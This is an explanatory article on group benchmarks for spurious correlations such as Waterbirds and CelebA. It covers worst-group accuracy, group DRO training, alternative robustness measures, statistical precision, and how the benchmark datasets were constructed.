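# Group annotations and worst-group accuracy as definitions of spurious attributes

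## What problem do group benchmarks try to solve?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training examples but stops predicting it when the examples change. Group benchmarks are datasets for measuring how much worse a model performs when that happens. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced one of the most widely used, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It is a set of bird pictures that a classifier has to sort into waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) and landbirds (everything else). Most of the training pictures show waterbirds against water and landbirds against forest, so a classifier can get most of the answers right from the background alone, but it will then misclassify a mallard in a forest.

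The *label* is the answer the model must give, which in Waterbirds is waterbird or landbird. An *attribute* is some other property of the picture, here the background, which is water or land. The background is the *spurious attribute* because the benchmark's builders named it as something the model should not rely on, although it correlates with the label in training. The *training distribution* is the mix of pictures the model learns from, and the *test distribution* is the mix used to evaluate it. Most models learn by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), or ordinary training, which adjusts the model to make its average loss, a numerical measure of error, as small as possible over the training examples.

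The problem comes from averaging. ERM weights every picture equally, so a rare kind of picture has little effect on what the model learns. If testers then report average accuracy on a test set with the same mix, the rare pictures also have little effect on the score.

To avoid this problem, the builders divide the pictures by both attribute and label. Two backgrounds and two kinds of bird give four *groups*, such as waterbirds on land. The *majority groups* are those where the training correlation holds (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the *minority groups* are the rarer ones where it does not. A *group annotation* is the recorded attribute value, "water" or "land", that places a picture in its group. Testers use it for scoring, but the model is not given it at test time. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. With attribute *a* and label *y*, a group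 is a pair *g* = (*a*, *y*), and the score is the minimum of accuracy(*g*) over all *g*.

### A classifier that never looks at the bird

An *attribute-only classifier* is given only the attribute and predicts the label most often paired with it in training. Here the attribute is the background, so the classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water and "landbird" whenever there is land. The table compares its results with those of a real network. The picture counts appear in both *SwordBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for steering image models, and *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for finding groups without annotations. The last column comes from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and gives results for a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, trained by ERM.

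| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | Background-only accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 96.3% |

The background-only classifier correctly labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (3,498 + 1,057), or 95%. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and the classifier correctly labels 2,897 of 5,794 pictures, or 50%, which is no better than chance. It gets every picture wrong in two of the four groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

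Nothing about the classifier changed between the 95% and the 50%. Only the share of pictures whose background fits the bird changed. If that share is *p* for both kinds of bird, then the classifier's overall accuracy is also *p*, and whoever assembles the test set can produce any grade from 0% to 100% by choosing the mix. The four group accuracies stay at 100, 0, 0 and 100 whatever the mix is. This is the practical case for scoring by group: the result no longer depends on how many mallards happened to be in the woods on the day someone collected the test data. (A change in how common the groups are, with the pictures inside each group staying as they were, goes by the name of *group shift*.)

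Real networks do look at the bird, at least somewhat. The ResNet-50 in the table gets nearly three quarters of the minority pictures right. It still fails much more often on these pictures than on the rest, which is hard to see from the 97.3% average accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for it. That average is weighted. Because the Waterbirds test set contains far more minority pictures than the training set, Sagawa and colleagues adopted the convention of weighting each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training data, and the published averages follow it. Applying these weights to the table (73%, 4%, 1% and 22%, going down the rows) gives 97.3%. Counting every test picture equally would give about 86%.

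The gap can be far wider than that. Sagawa and colleagues stopped one ERM network after a single pass through the training pictures, and it reached 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the imaginary classifier's 95% and 0%. When they let the network train until it fitted the training data perfectly, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The 72.6% in the table is higher still, in part because Liu and colleagues chose their training settings by looking at worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Ordinary training therefore has no single score on Waterbirds, and a comparison between methods needs a baseline with comparable tuning. These results date from 2019 and 2021 and use an architecture that was already a few years old, but the setup is still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) trains a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and uses worst-group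 accuracy as its main measure.

### Where the recipe came from

The 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues was mainly about a training method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, whereas ERM minimises the average loss. They wanted models that hold up when the mix of groups differs between training and testing. They credit the method to earlier work, which had applied it to shifts in label frequencies and data sources. Their contribution was to form the groups from a suspected shortcut, using prior knowledge of which correlations mislead models, and to try the method on large neural networks that can fit their training data perfectly. The benchmarks began as test cases for the method and were later used beyond the paper.

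The other two benchmarks besides Waterbirds were made by adding groups to existing datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender, because few of the men are blond. MultiNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). The spurious attribute is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, which correlates with the label "contradiction". MultiNLI has six groups, one for each combination of the three labels and two attribute values.

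In both datasets, the smallest group makes up less than 1% of the training data. CelebA has 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training pictures, and MultiNLI has 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 training pairs. A model could misclassify every blond man in a test set with the same mix and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. The ERM models of 2019 had an average accuracy of 94.8% on CelebA but only 41.1% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, where the model was the language model BERT, average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

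Worst-group accuracy and benchmarks with group annotations came into wide use. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, calls worst-group accuracy the most common metric for robustness to them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists Waterbirds and CelebA among four "widely used" benchmarks. At least one paper uses such a benchmark for something other than comparing training methods. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) tests a hypothetical licensing scheme on Waterbirds, in which developers must give a regulator statistical evidence that their models' predictions do not rely on the background. This requirement depends on having a measurable definition of "relying on the background".

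### Defining a word by how to measure it

An *operational definition* fixes the meaning of a term by the procedure for measuring it. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) retells his main example, length. People measure a football pitch with a rod and the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. Bridgman thought that two procedures strictly define two concepts, and that physicists may use the word "length" for both only because the procedures agree wherever both apply.

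Philosophers now mostly regard strict operationalism as extreme, and nobody needs it to use Waterbirds. A group benchmark is operational in a weaker sense. On such a benchmark, "the model suffers from a spurious correlation" comes to mean "the model does badly on at least one of these groups", which anyone with the data can check. Bridgman's warning about using one name for different operations still applies. Waterbirds and CelebA scores come from different operations on different attributes. Measurements by rod and by light beam can be compared where both methods work, but the two benchmarks have no such overlap. It is a hypothesis that they both measure one thing called "robustness to spurious correlations", and a high score on one does not establish a high score on the other.

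Whoever builds a group benchmark has to decide which attribute to name, how to divide the data into groups, and which score to report, because the data don't determine any of these choices.

Benchmarks built on CelebA differ in which attributes they treat as spurious. The dataset records 40 yes-or-no properties of each face. Sagawa and colleagues made blond hair the label and gender the spurious attribute. *SwordBench* uses the same photographs but makes gender the label and treats the other 39 properties, including blond hair, as the concepts to remove.

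The division into groups matters just as much. One example is CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must label toxic or non-toxic. The suspected shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. The standard scoring combines eight identities with two labels to make 16 groups, which can overlap because one comment may mention several identities. Group DRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so to train with that method, Liu and colleagues merged them into four, based on whether a comment mentions any identity and whether it is toxic. Their ERM model recognised 74.6% of the toxic comments that mention Black people and 57.4% of those that mention Christians. The four-group version hides this difference because it puts both kinds of comment in the same group, whose accuracy must be higher than that of its weakest part.

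The ResNet-50 in the table above has a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. The plain mean of its four group accuracies is 85.4%, its accuracy on the minority groups alone is about 73%, and its average weighted by each group's share of the training data is 97.3%. *The Clever Hans Mirage* lists versions of all of these as measures in use. Readers who each saw a different one would form quite different opinions of the same network.

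Other definitions of "spurious" do not depend on groups or scores. Under the causal definition, an attribute is spurious if it correlates with the label without causing it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as the usual meaning in statistics and most of science, and gives a popular test for causation: intervene on one variable and see whether the other changes. Moving a gull into a forest leaves it a gull, so the background is spurious by this test. The invariance definition concerns the model's behaviour, and requires its prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes but the bird does not.

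Researchers often use these definitions together. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), for example, calls the attribute "causally irrelevant" to the label and then measures success by worst-group accuracy. But the two definitions can disagree about whether a model relies on the attribute. When *ExMap* removed the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test pictures, the mean accuracy of its ERM network fell from 98.1% to 44.2%, as expected of a model that relies on backgrounds. But the mean accuracy of *ExMap*'s own method, which had a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, also fell, from 96.0% to 78.5%. Some of that drop may only reflect the fact that the network had never been shown a bird without a background. Even so, a model can be accurate in every group and still change its predictions with the background. Suppose a model classifies 90% of landbirds correctly over land and 90% of the same birds correctly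 over water, but misses different birds each time. Its accuracy is the same in both groups, but swapping the background changes its answer for one landbird in five.

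## What does worst-group accuracy measure?

Worst-group accuracy describes a model's weakest group, but it also puts a floor under the model's accuracy on a whole family of test sets. Sagawa and colleagues derive this floor by treating the data as a mixture. Let *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on be the distributions of examples inside each of the *m* groups. In Waterbirds *m* is 4, and one of the four distributions covers pictures of waterbirds on land. A test distribution *Q* takes a share *q* from each group, where the shares are never negative and add up to one:

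*Q* = *q*₁*P*₁ + *q*₂*P*₂ + … + *q*ₘ*P*ₘ

A group shift changes only the shares, so the model's accuracy on each group stays the same. Its accuracy on *Q* is then a weighted average:

accuracy on *Q* = *q*₁ × accuracy(1) + *q*₂ × accuracy(2) + … + *q*ₘ × accuracy(*m*)

This expression is linear in the shares, so moving 1% of the test set from one group to another changes the overall accuracy by 1% of the difference between the two group accuracies, whatever the mix was before. Overall accuracy is therefore lowest when every example comes from the weakest group.

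Suppose a model correctly classifies 98% of landbirds on land, 80% of landbirds on water, 70% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives its overall accuracy on four test sets.

| Test mix | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The Waterbirds training mix (73%, 4%, 1%, 22%) | 96.3% |
| Equal shares | 85.8% |
| Half waterbirds on land, the rest in equal shares | 80.5% |
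| Only waterbirds on land | 70% |

Accuracy can't fall below 70% for any mix of the groups, because a weighted average is never smaller than its smallest term. The last mix reaches exactly 70%. So a worst-group accuracy of 70% guarantees at least 70% accuracy under every possible group shift, but other changes in the data could reduce it below 70%.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The derivation only works if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) state this assumption formally in *Beyond Invariance*. How often each label occurs with each attribute may change, but the distribution of inputs for a given label and attribute may not. They imagine a hidden common cause, such as the patients' hospital. A new hospital might have more women with a certain disease, but the assumption requires their X-rays to look the same there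 as elsewhere. They might look different if the new hospital has a different scanner. Sun and colleagues call the assumption the central weakness of their approach, and note that it becomes more plausible as the builders record more attributes. But recording more attributes also creates more groups, with fewer examples in each.

Every relevant group also has to exist in the data. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, and the water backgrounds are ocean and natural lake. No mixture of the four groups includes a mallard in a car park, so worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how well a model would classify one.

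The derivation allows label frequencies to change as well as backgrounds, so the worst mix in the table consists entirely of waterbirds. If waterbirds always made up a quarter of the pictures and only the backgrounds could change, the invented model's lowest possible accuracy would be 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 70% = 77.5%. The better figure is 70% if the mix of birds could really change, and 77.5% otherwise. A low worst-group accuracy may also just mean that one of the labels is hard to recognise.

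Finally, all mixtures count equally, however unlikely they are. A test set of nothing but waterbirds in forests matters as much as one that differs slightly from the training data. This makes sense when the future mix is unknown, but when it is known, ignoring it makes predictions worse. Sun and colleagues measured this effect using a method that trains a classifier to predict the label and the attribute together, estimates the mix of groups in a batch of unlabelled test examples, and adjusts the predictions to fit that mix. They tested it on chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute. The two were strongly correlated in the training data, and the 21 test mixes ranged from one extreme correlation to the opposite one. The ordinary ERM model got steadily worse as the mix moved away from the training data. Models designed to ignore the attribute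 performed about equally well on every mix. The adjusted classifier outperformed them when the label and the attribute were correlated in either direction, because the patient's sex was then useful evidence about the disease.

The same paper's CelebA results show how much can depend on the choice of score. The adjusted classifier was right on 95.6% of the test pictures but on only 47.4% of the blond men. A version without the adjustment, tuned for its worst group, was right on 84.7% of the blond men. Weighting its published group accuracies by the size of each group in the test set gives an average of about 93.2%. A developer who was sure that future pictures would resemble the CelebA test set and cared only about the total number of errors would choose the adjusted classifier, even though its worst-group accuracy is 37 points lower.

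### When the examples inside a group change

A small group's training examples represent it poorly, so its future members may well look different. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested the effect of such a shift in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, changing only the smallest group of each benchmark between training and test. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards, in training and all seabirds, such as gulls, in the test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees.

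The table compares group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group, with the method Jo and colleagues propose. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on the original benchmark, then on the changed one. The Waterbirds figures use corrected labels for three species.

| Benchmark | Group DRO | Jo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 94.1% → 91.7% | 95.1% → 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% → 59.8% | 90.4% → 72.1% |
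| Coloured digits | 73.1% → 65.9% | 73.6% → 71.8% |

The CelebA result is the most striking. On the standard benchmark, group DRO appears to guarantee 89% accuracy for any mix of hair colour and gender. Accuracy falls by 30 points when the blond men wear glasses, even though the group definitions stay the same. The size of the drop is uncertain because few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, and a complete separation between training and test is harsher than most real changes would be. But a change that the group annotations don't cover can clearly undo the guarantee.

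An *ambiguity set* is the set of test distributions that a training method is designed to handle. For group DRO, it contains every mixture of the groups, with the distribution within each group fixed. Jo and colleagues enlarge it by also letting the distribution within each group shift by a limited distance. This distance is proportional to 1/√*n* for a group of *n* training examples, so smaller groups can shift further. They measure distance in the network's last internal layer, where similar-looking pictures should lie close together. During training, the algorithm shifts each example's position in that layer in the direction that increases the loss, and the network learns from the shifted version. This helps in all three tests but still leaves an 18-point drop on CelebA. Users of the method also have to choose the permitted distance without knowing how the data will change.

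### Scoring the worst examples, or a milder worst case

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, does not require groups. It is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss, such as the worst 5%. CVaR equals the highest average loss over all test distributions in which no example becomes more than 1/α times as common as before.

If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, a test set drawn only from that group is one of the distributions that CVaR covers. CVaR is therefore at least as high as the loss on any such group, including groups defined by attributes that nobody has thought of.

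This generality makes the measure pessimistic. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training data has 56 of the 4,795 pictures, or 1.2%, so α would have to be that small to cover it. A model with 97.3% average accuracy gets 2.7% of pictures wrong, so its worst 1.2% would consist entirely of errors and the guaranteed accuracy would be 0%. When testers count only right and wrong answers, CVaR adds no information to the average, because a model with an error rate *e* has an error rate of *e*/α on its worst fraction α, up to a maximum of 100%. Two models with the same average accuracy therefore always have the same CVaR, even if one of them makes all its mistakes on waterbirds in forests and the other spreads them evenly.

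A graded loss, which also reflects how confident the model was, can separate the two models. But the examples with the highest loss may include blurred and mislabelled pictures that no model should be expected to get right. Sagawa and colleagues chose named groups for a similar reason, since very broad ambiguity sets can produce models optimized for implausible test data. Groups narrow the set, but using them requires knowing the attribute.

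Another measure keeps the groups but limits how far their proportions can shift. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, define *δ-worst accuracy* as the lowest accuracy over all mixes of the groups within a distance δ of a reference mix. If every group has an equal share in the reference mix, δ-worst accuracy equals the mean of the group accuracies when δ = 0 and worst-group accuracy when δ is large enough. With four groups and distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, δ = 0.05 lets a single group grow from 25% of the test set to about 39%, and δ = 0.5 lets it grow to about 73%.

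On Waterbirds, their ERM model has a mean group accuracy of 88.1%, which falls to 84.3% at δ = 0.05, 76.7% at δ = 0.5 and 70.7% for the worst group. Group DRO scores 91.7%, 91.2%, 90.4% and 89.9%, so the choice of δ barely matters for that model. It does matter for other comparisons. On CelebA, Wei and colleagues compared their own method, which rescales the predictions of a finished model, with training on a subsample in which all groups are the same size. Their method is slightly ahead on the mean (89.1% against 88.8%), but a small change in the mix reverses the ranking (86.8% against 87.7% at δ = 0.05), and it is five points behind on the worst group (79.4% against 84.5%). The practical difficulty is that someone has to justify a reference mix and a value of δ, whereas worst-group accuracy needs neither.

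### Training for the worst group

Group DRO uses the same worst case as a training objective, so the algorithm has to adjust the model and the worst mix together. It keeps a weight for each group, and the weights add up to one. At each step, it does the following:

1. It picks a group at random, then a training example from that group, and computes the model's loss on the example.
2. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again.
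3. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, the algorithm picks a waterbird on land with a loss of 1.2, and η is 0.1. That group's weight is multiplied by exp(0.12), or about 1.13. After rescaling, it is 0.273 and the other three are 0.242 each. Groups with persistently high losses gain weight, and the model learns more from their examples. An earlier version of group DRO switched at each step to whichever group had the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that gradual updates made training more stable. They also proved that their algorithm converges, but only for convex losses (roughly, losses with a single valley), which large neural networks do not have.

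A simpler approach is to give rare groups a larger, fixed weight. Sagawa and colleagues tried this with weights inversely proportional to group size. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO. A rare group is not always the hardest to learn, and fixed weights cannot adjust to the groups on which the model has high loss. If the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights always gives the same solution as group DRO, but for other losses there may be no such set.

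Group DRO did not work at first. Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks in the usual way, until the networks classified almost every training example correctly. The training loss was then close to zero for every group, including the worst, so group DRO had little left to improve. The failures appeared only on new examples. The CelebA network classified the blond men in the training set correctly but got most of those in the test set wrong.

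The remedy was stronger *regularisation*, which means restricting a network so that it cannot fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on large network weights, making it 10,000 times stronger than usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger for CelebA. They also tried stopping training early, after one pass through the pictures or three passes through the sentence pairs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM and then for group DRO.

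| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularisation alone did not help the weakest group. It made ERM worse on both image datasets. A restricted network has to get some training examples wrong, and ERM sacrifices the rare ones because they hardly affect the average. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 40.4% of the worst CelebA group correctly even in training, while group DRO reached 93.4%. (Waterbirds is a partial exception to the initial failure, since group DRO gained 17 points there even with the usual settings.)

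Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant they tuned. The term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

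Later methods have improved only slightly on group DRO on the standard benchmarks. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, group DRO scores 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, while the best methods score 90.8% and 91.0%. Sun and colleagues discarded examples until all groups were the same size, then used ordinary training. This did about as well as group DRO on both image datasets, but on MultiNLI it scored 67.9% against group DRO's 76.8%.

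### How precise is the score?

A group's accuracy is a proportion estimated from a limited number of test examples. If the true accuracy is *p* and the group has *n* examples, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.1 points for group DRO's 91.4% on Waterbirds, 2.3 points for its 88.9% on CelebA and 1.4 points for its 77.7% on MultiNLI. Solving the formula for *n* gives worst groups of roughly 650, 190 and 880 test examples. The first two are close to the sizes of the smallest test groups, 642 for Waterbirds and 180 for CelebA.

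With 180 photographs of blond men, each one counts for 0.56 percentage points. Group DRO classified 160 correctly (88.9%) and fixed weights 150 (83.3%), a difference of ten photographs. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, seven methods have CelebA scores between 88.8% and 91.0%, a range of four photographs and about one standard deviation. Two methods tested on the same photographs tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than this suggests, but the results still do not establish a ranking of the seven.

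The margins of error in such tables often describe how much the score varies when researchers retrain the same kind of model from a different random starting point. That variation can be large. Over five runs, the ERM model of Wei and colleagues averaged 44.9% on the worst CelebA group, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. More training runs make the average more precise, but they cannot show how the model would do on a different 180 men, because every run is tested on the same 180.

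The problem is worse in benchmarks with many groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses diabetes data in which almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 examples. With 25 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 8 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unreliable for small groups with very high or very low accuracy. If a model gets all 25 examples right, putting the observed 100% into the formula gives a standard deviation of zero, as though the result were certain.

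Sagawa and colleagues put half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds test set on land to reduce sampling error. In the training data, only about 5% of waterbirds are on land. With the same proportion in the test set, about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land, and an accuracy of 91.4% on that group would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With half of them on land, the standard deviation is 1.1 points. They could choose the proportion because they made the images by pasting birds onto backgrounds. More images of blond men can't be made for CelebA in this way. For MultiNLI, they moved examples out of the training data to make the validation and test sets larger.

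The balanced test set makes the group accuracies more precise but distorts the average. Half of its waterbirds are pictured in forests, which does not match the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the average by each group's share of the training set. Sun and colleagues instead use the test set's proportions and report an average of 93.2% for their ERM model on Waterbirds. With the training weights, the same group accuracies give 97.7%. A reader who compared the 93.2% with another paper's 97% could mistake a difference in weighting for a difference between models.

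Taking the minimum also biases the score downward. Suppose two groups both have a true accuracy of 90%, and each estimate is independently either 88% or 92%, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the lower of the two is 92% only when both are, which happens a quarter of the time, and 88% otherwise, so it averages 89%, one point below the true accuracy. The bias grows with the number of groups. If every group has a true accuracy of 90% and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of four estimates averages about 87.9% and the lowest of sixteen about 86.5%.

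The bias almost disappears when one group's accuracy is far below the others', because that group then has the lowest measured accuracy every time. One of the ERM models that Sun and colleagues trained on CelebA classified 40.3% of blond men correctly and at least 86% of every other group, so its worst-group score is hardly biased. The bias is largest when the group accuracies are equal, and methods such as group DRO bring them closer together. This effect alone makes the methods' improvement over ERM look slightly smaller than it is.

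## What changes when the correlation is built in rather than found?

Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds by pasting the two together. In CelebA, the correlation between hair colour and gender was already in the photographs, so they only had to sort the pictures into groups. The two correlations differ in form as well as strength, and only the one in Waterbirds can be adjusted.

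### How each dataset came about

The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs labeled by species, each with a mask marking the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues divided the species into waterbirds and landbirds. The waterbirds are the seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and the waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species counts as a landbird, so a few waterbirds are mislabeled. They then used the masks to cut out the birds and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. In the training set, they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

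The training and test pictures follow CUB's official split. A random 20% of the training birds became a validation set, with backgrounds split evenly as in the test set. The validation set therefore has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice the 56 in the training set. With the training set's proportions, it would have had about 13.

Sagawa and colleagues point out that a developer would normally hold back a random part of the available data for validation, which would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. They balanced the Waterbirds validation set to make their comparison of training methods more stable. As a result, anyone who tunes a model on Waterbirds has better information about the rare groups than the training data could provide.

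CelebA required no new images. Its existing tag for blond hair became the label, its "Male" tag became the attribute, and the official training, validation and test sets stayed the same. The label "dark" covers everyone without the blond tag. The validation set has only 182 pictures of blond men, about 1% of the total. Image generators can now produce more, but adding generated pictures would mean the dataset was no longer purely natural.

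### Two correlations with different shapes

CelebA's training set contains 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The table compares it with the Waterbirds training set. The last row gives the ordinary correlation coefficient between attribute and label, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures with the rarer label | 23% are waterbirds | 15% are blond |
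| Share when the attribute favours that label | 85% of birds on water | 24% of women |
| Share when the attribute disfavours it | 1.6% of birds on land | 2.0% of men |
| Accuracy of always giving the commoner label | 77% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the attribute-only classifier | 95% | 85% |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.87 | 0.31 |

On Waterbirds, knowing the background raises the accuracy of a guesser that can't see the bird from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, knowing gender adds nothing, because most women are not blond either. The best classifier that uses only gender answers "not blond" for everyone, so it gets every blond woman and every blond man wrong. The stereotyped rule that all women are blond and all men are not would be right only 55% of the time. The simple explanation given for Waterbirds, that the model uses the attribute and ignores the rest of the picture, therefore can't apply to CelebA.

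Gender can still mislead a CelebA model when the hair is ambiguous. Suppose a certain hair appearance is ten times as common among blond people as among non-blond people, for both men and women. The training set has about 3.1 non-blond women for each blond one, so the odds that a woman with this hair is blond are 10 to 3.1, or a probability of 76%. It has about 48 non-blond men for each blond one, so the odds for a man are 10 to 48, or 17%. A model that minimises its errors on this data would label the woman blond and the man non-blond, although their hair looks the same.

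A waterbird on land faces similar odds, since the training set has 62 landbirds on land for each one. But the training set also has 5.7 waterbirds on water for each landbird on water, so the background favors the wrong label for both minority groups, and the ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues was about equally weak on both. In CelebA, "blond" is the less likely label for both men and women, which fits with the errors of ERM models being concentrated on blond men.

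The words "majority" and "minority" also fit CelebA less well than Waterbirds. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) lists the ratio between the larger and the smaller group within each label. In Waterbirds it is 95:5 for both labels. In CelebA it is 94:6 among blond people but 52:48 among the rest. CelebA's largest group, non-blond women, goes against the correlation between being a woman and having blond hair.

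CelebA is difficult partly because the blond label is rare, whatever the person's gender. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained models with equal total weight on each label, ignoring the attribute. When they also stopped training at the point where worst-group validation accuracy was highest, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 77%, compared with 44% for ERM. On Waterbirds, the same change raised it only from 69% to 74%. Early stopping alone is unlikely to explain the CelebA gain, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point of their best ERM model in the same way and it reached only 47.8%. Balancing the labels without early stopping also helped little, reaching 46%.

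### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues ran each method with the best settings found in a search. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 28 points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and 41 points higher on CelebA. The table sets these results beside worst-group accuracies from three later comparisons. The first is from a paper by Joshi and colleagues, posted in 2023 and since revised. The second is from *SAGE* (2026), which presents a generative method for reducing spurious correlations. The third is from Roder and Schweighofer's *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which tested several methods on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

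| Source | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 85.7% | 78.7% | 89.4% |
| *SAGE* | 73.2% | 89.9% | 44.6% | 88.9% |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | 82.2% | – | – |

Group DRO's CelebA score has barely changed in seven years, while the ERM score varies by 34 points, probably mainly because of tuning. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for every method, including ERM, kept the three with the best worst-group validation accuracy and trained each of them three more times. Their ERM model reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy, but its average accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 94.9% in 2019. Labeling every image "not blond" would give a slightly higher average. ERM tuned in this way no longer represents what ordinary training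 produces without group labels.

Roder and Schweighofer instead used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so that the attribute would not influence the choice. This may explain why their group DRO score on Waterbirds is the lowest in the table. Group DRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds ranges from 6 to 28 points, depending on the tuning.

Some recent tables may contain less new evidence than they appear to. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 90.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on coloured digits. Jo and colleagues report the same three numbers. Separate training runs would be unlikely to match exactly on three datasets, so the figures probably come from a single set of experiments. The five runs by Roder and Schweighofer are better evidence of what a researcher would get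 today.

Changing the network has raised the scores more than changing the training method has. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ConvNext Large, a bigger image network pretrained on a much larger set of images. They used ordinary training and then refitted only the last layer.

### What control over the data makes possible

In the procedure Sagawa and colleagues describe, only a bird's label affects which kind of background it gets. The waterbirds on land should therefore resemble the waterbirds on water in species, size and pose, apart from chance differences, as in a randomised experiment. If a model does worse on one of these two groups, the cause is the background (or its combination with the bird), because nothing else differs systematically.

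In CelebA, lower accuracy on blond men than on blond women can't be attributed to gender alone. The two groups may also differ in the length and shade of their hair, in make-up, or in how photographers light them, and any of these could make the hair harder to classify. Researchers can't change only the gender of a face to check, the way they can put the same gull on two backgrounds.

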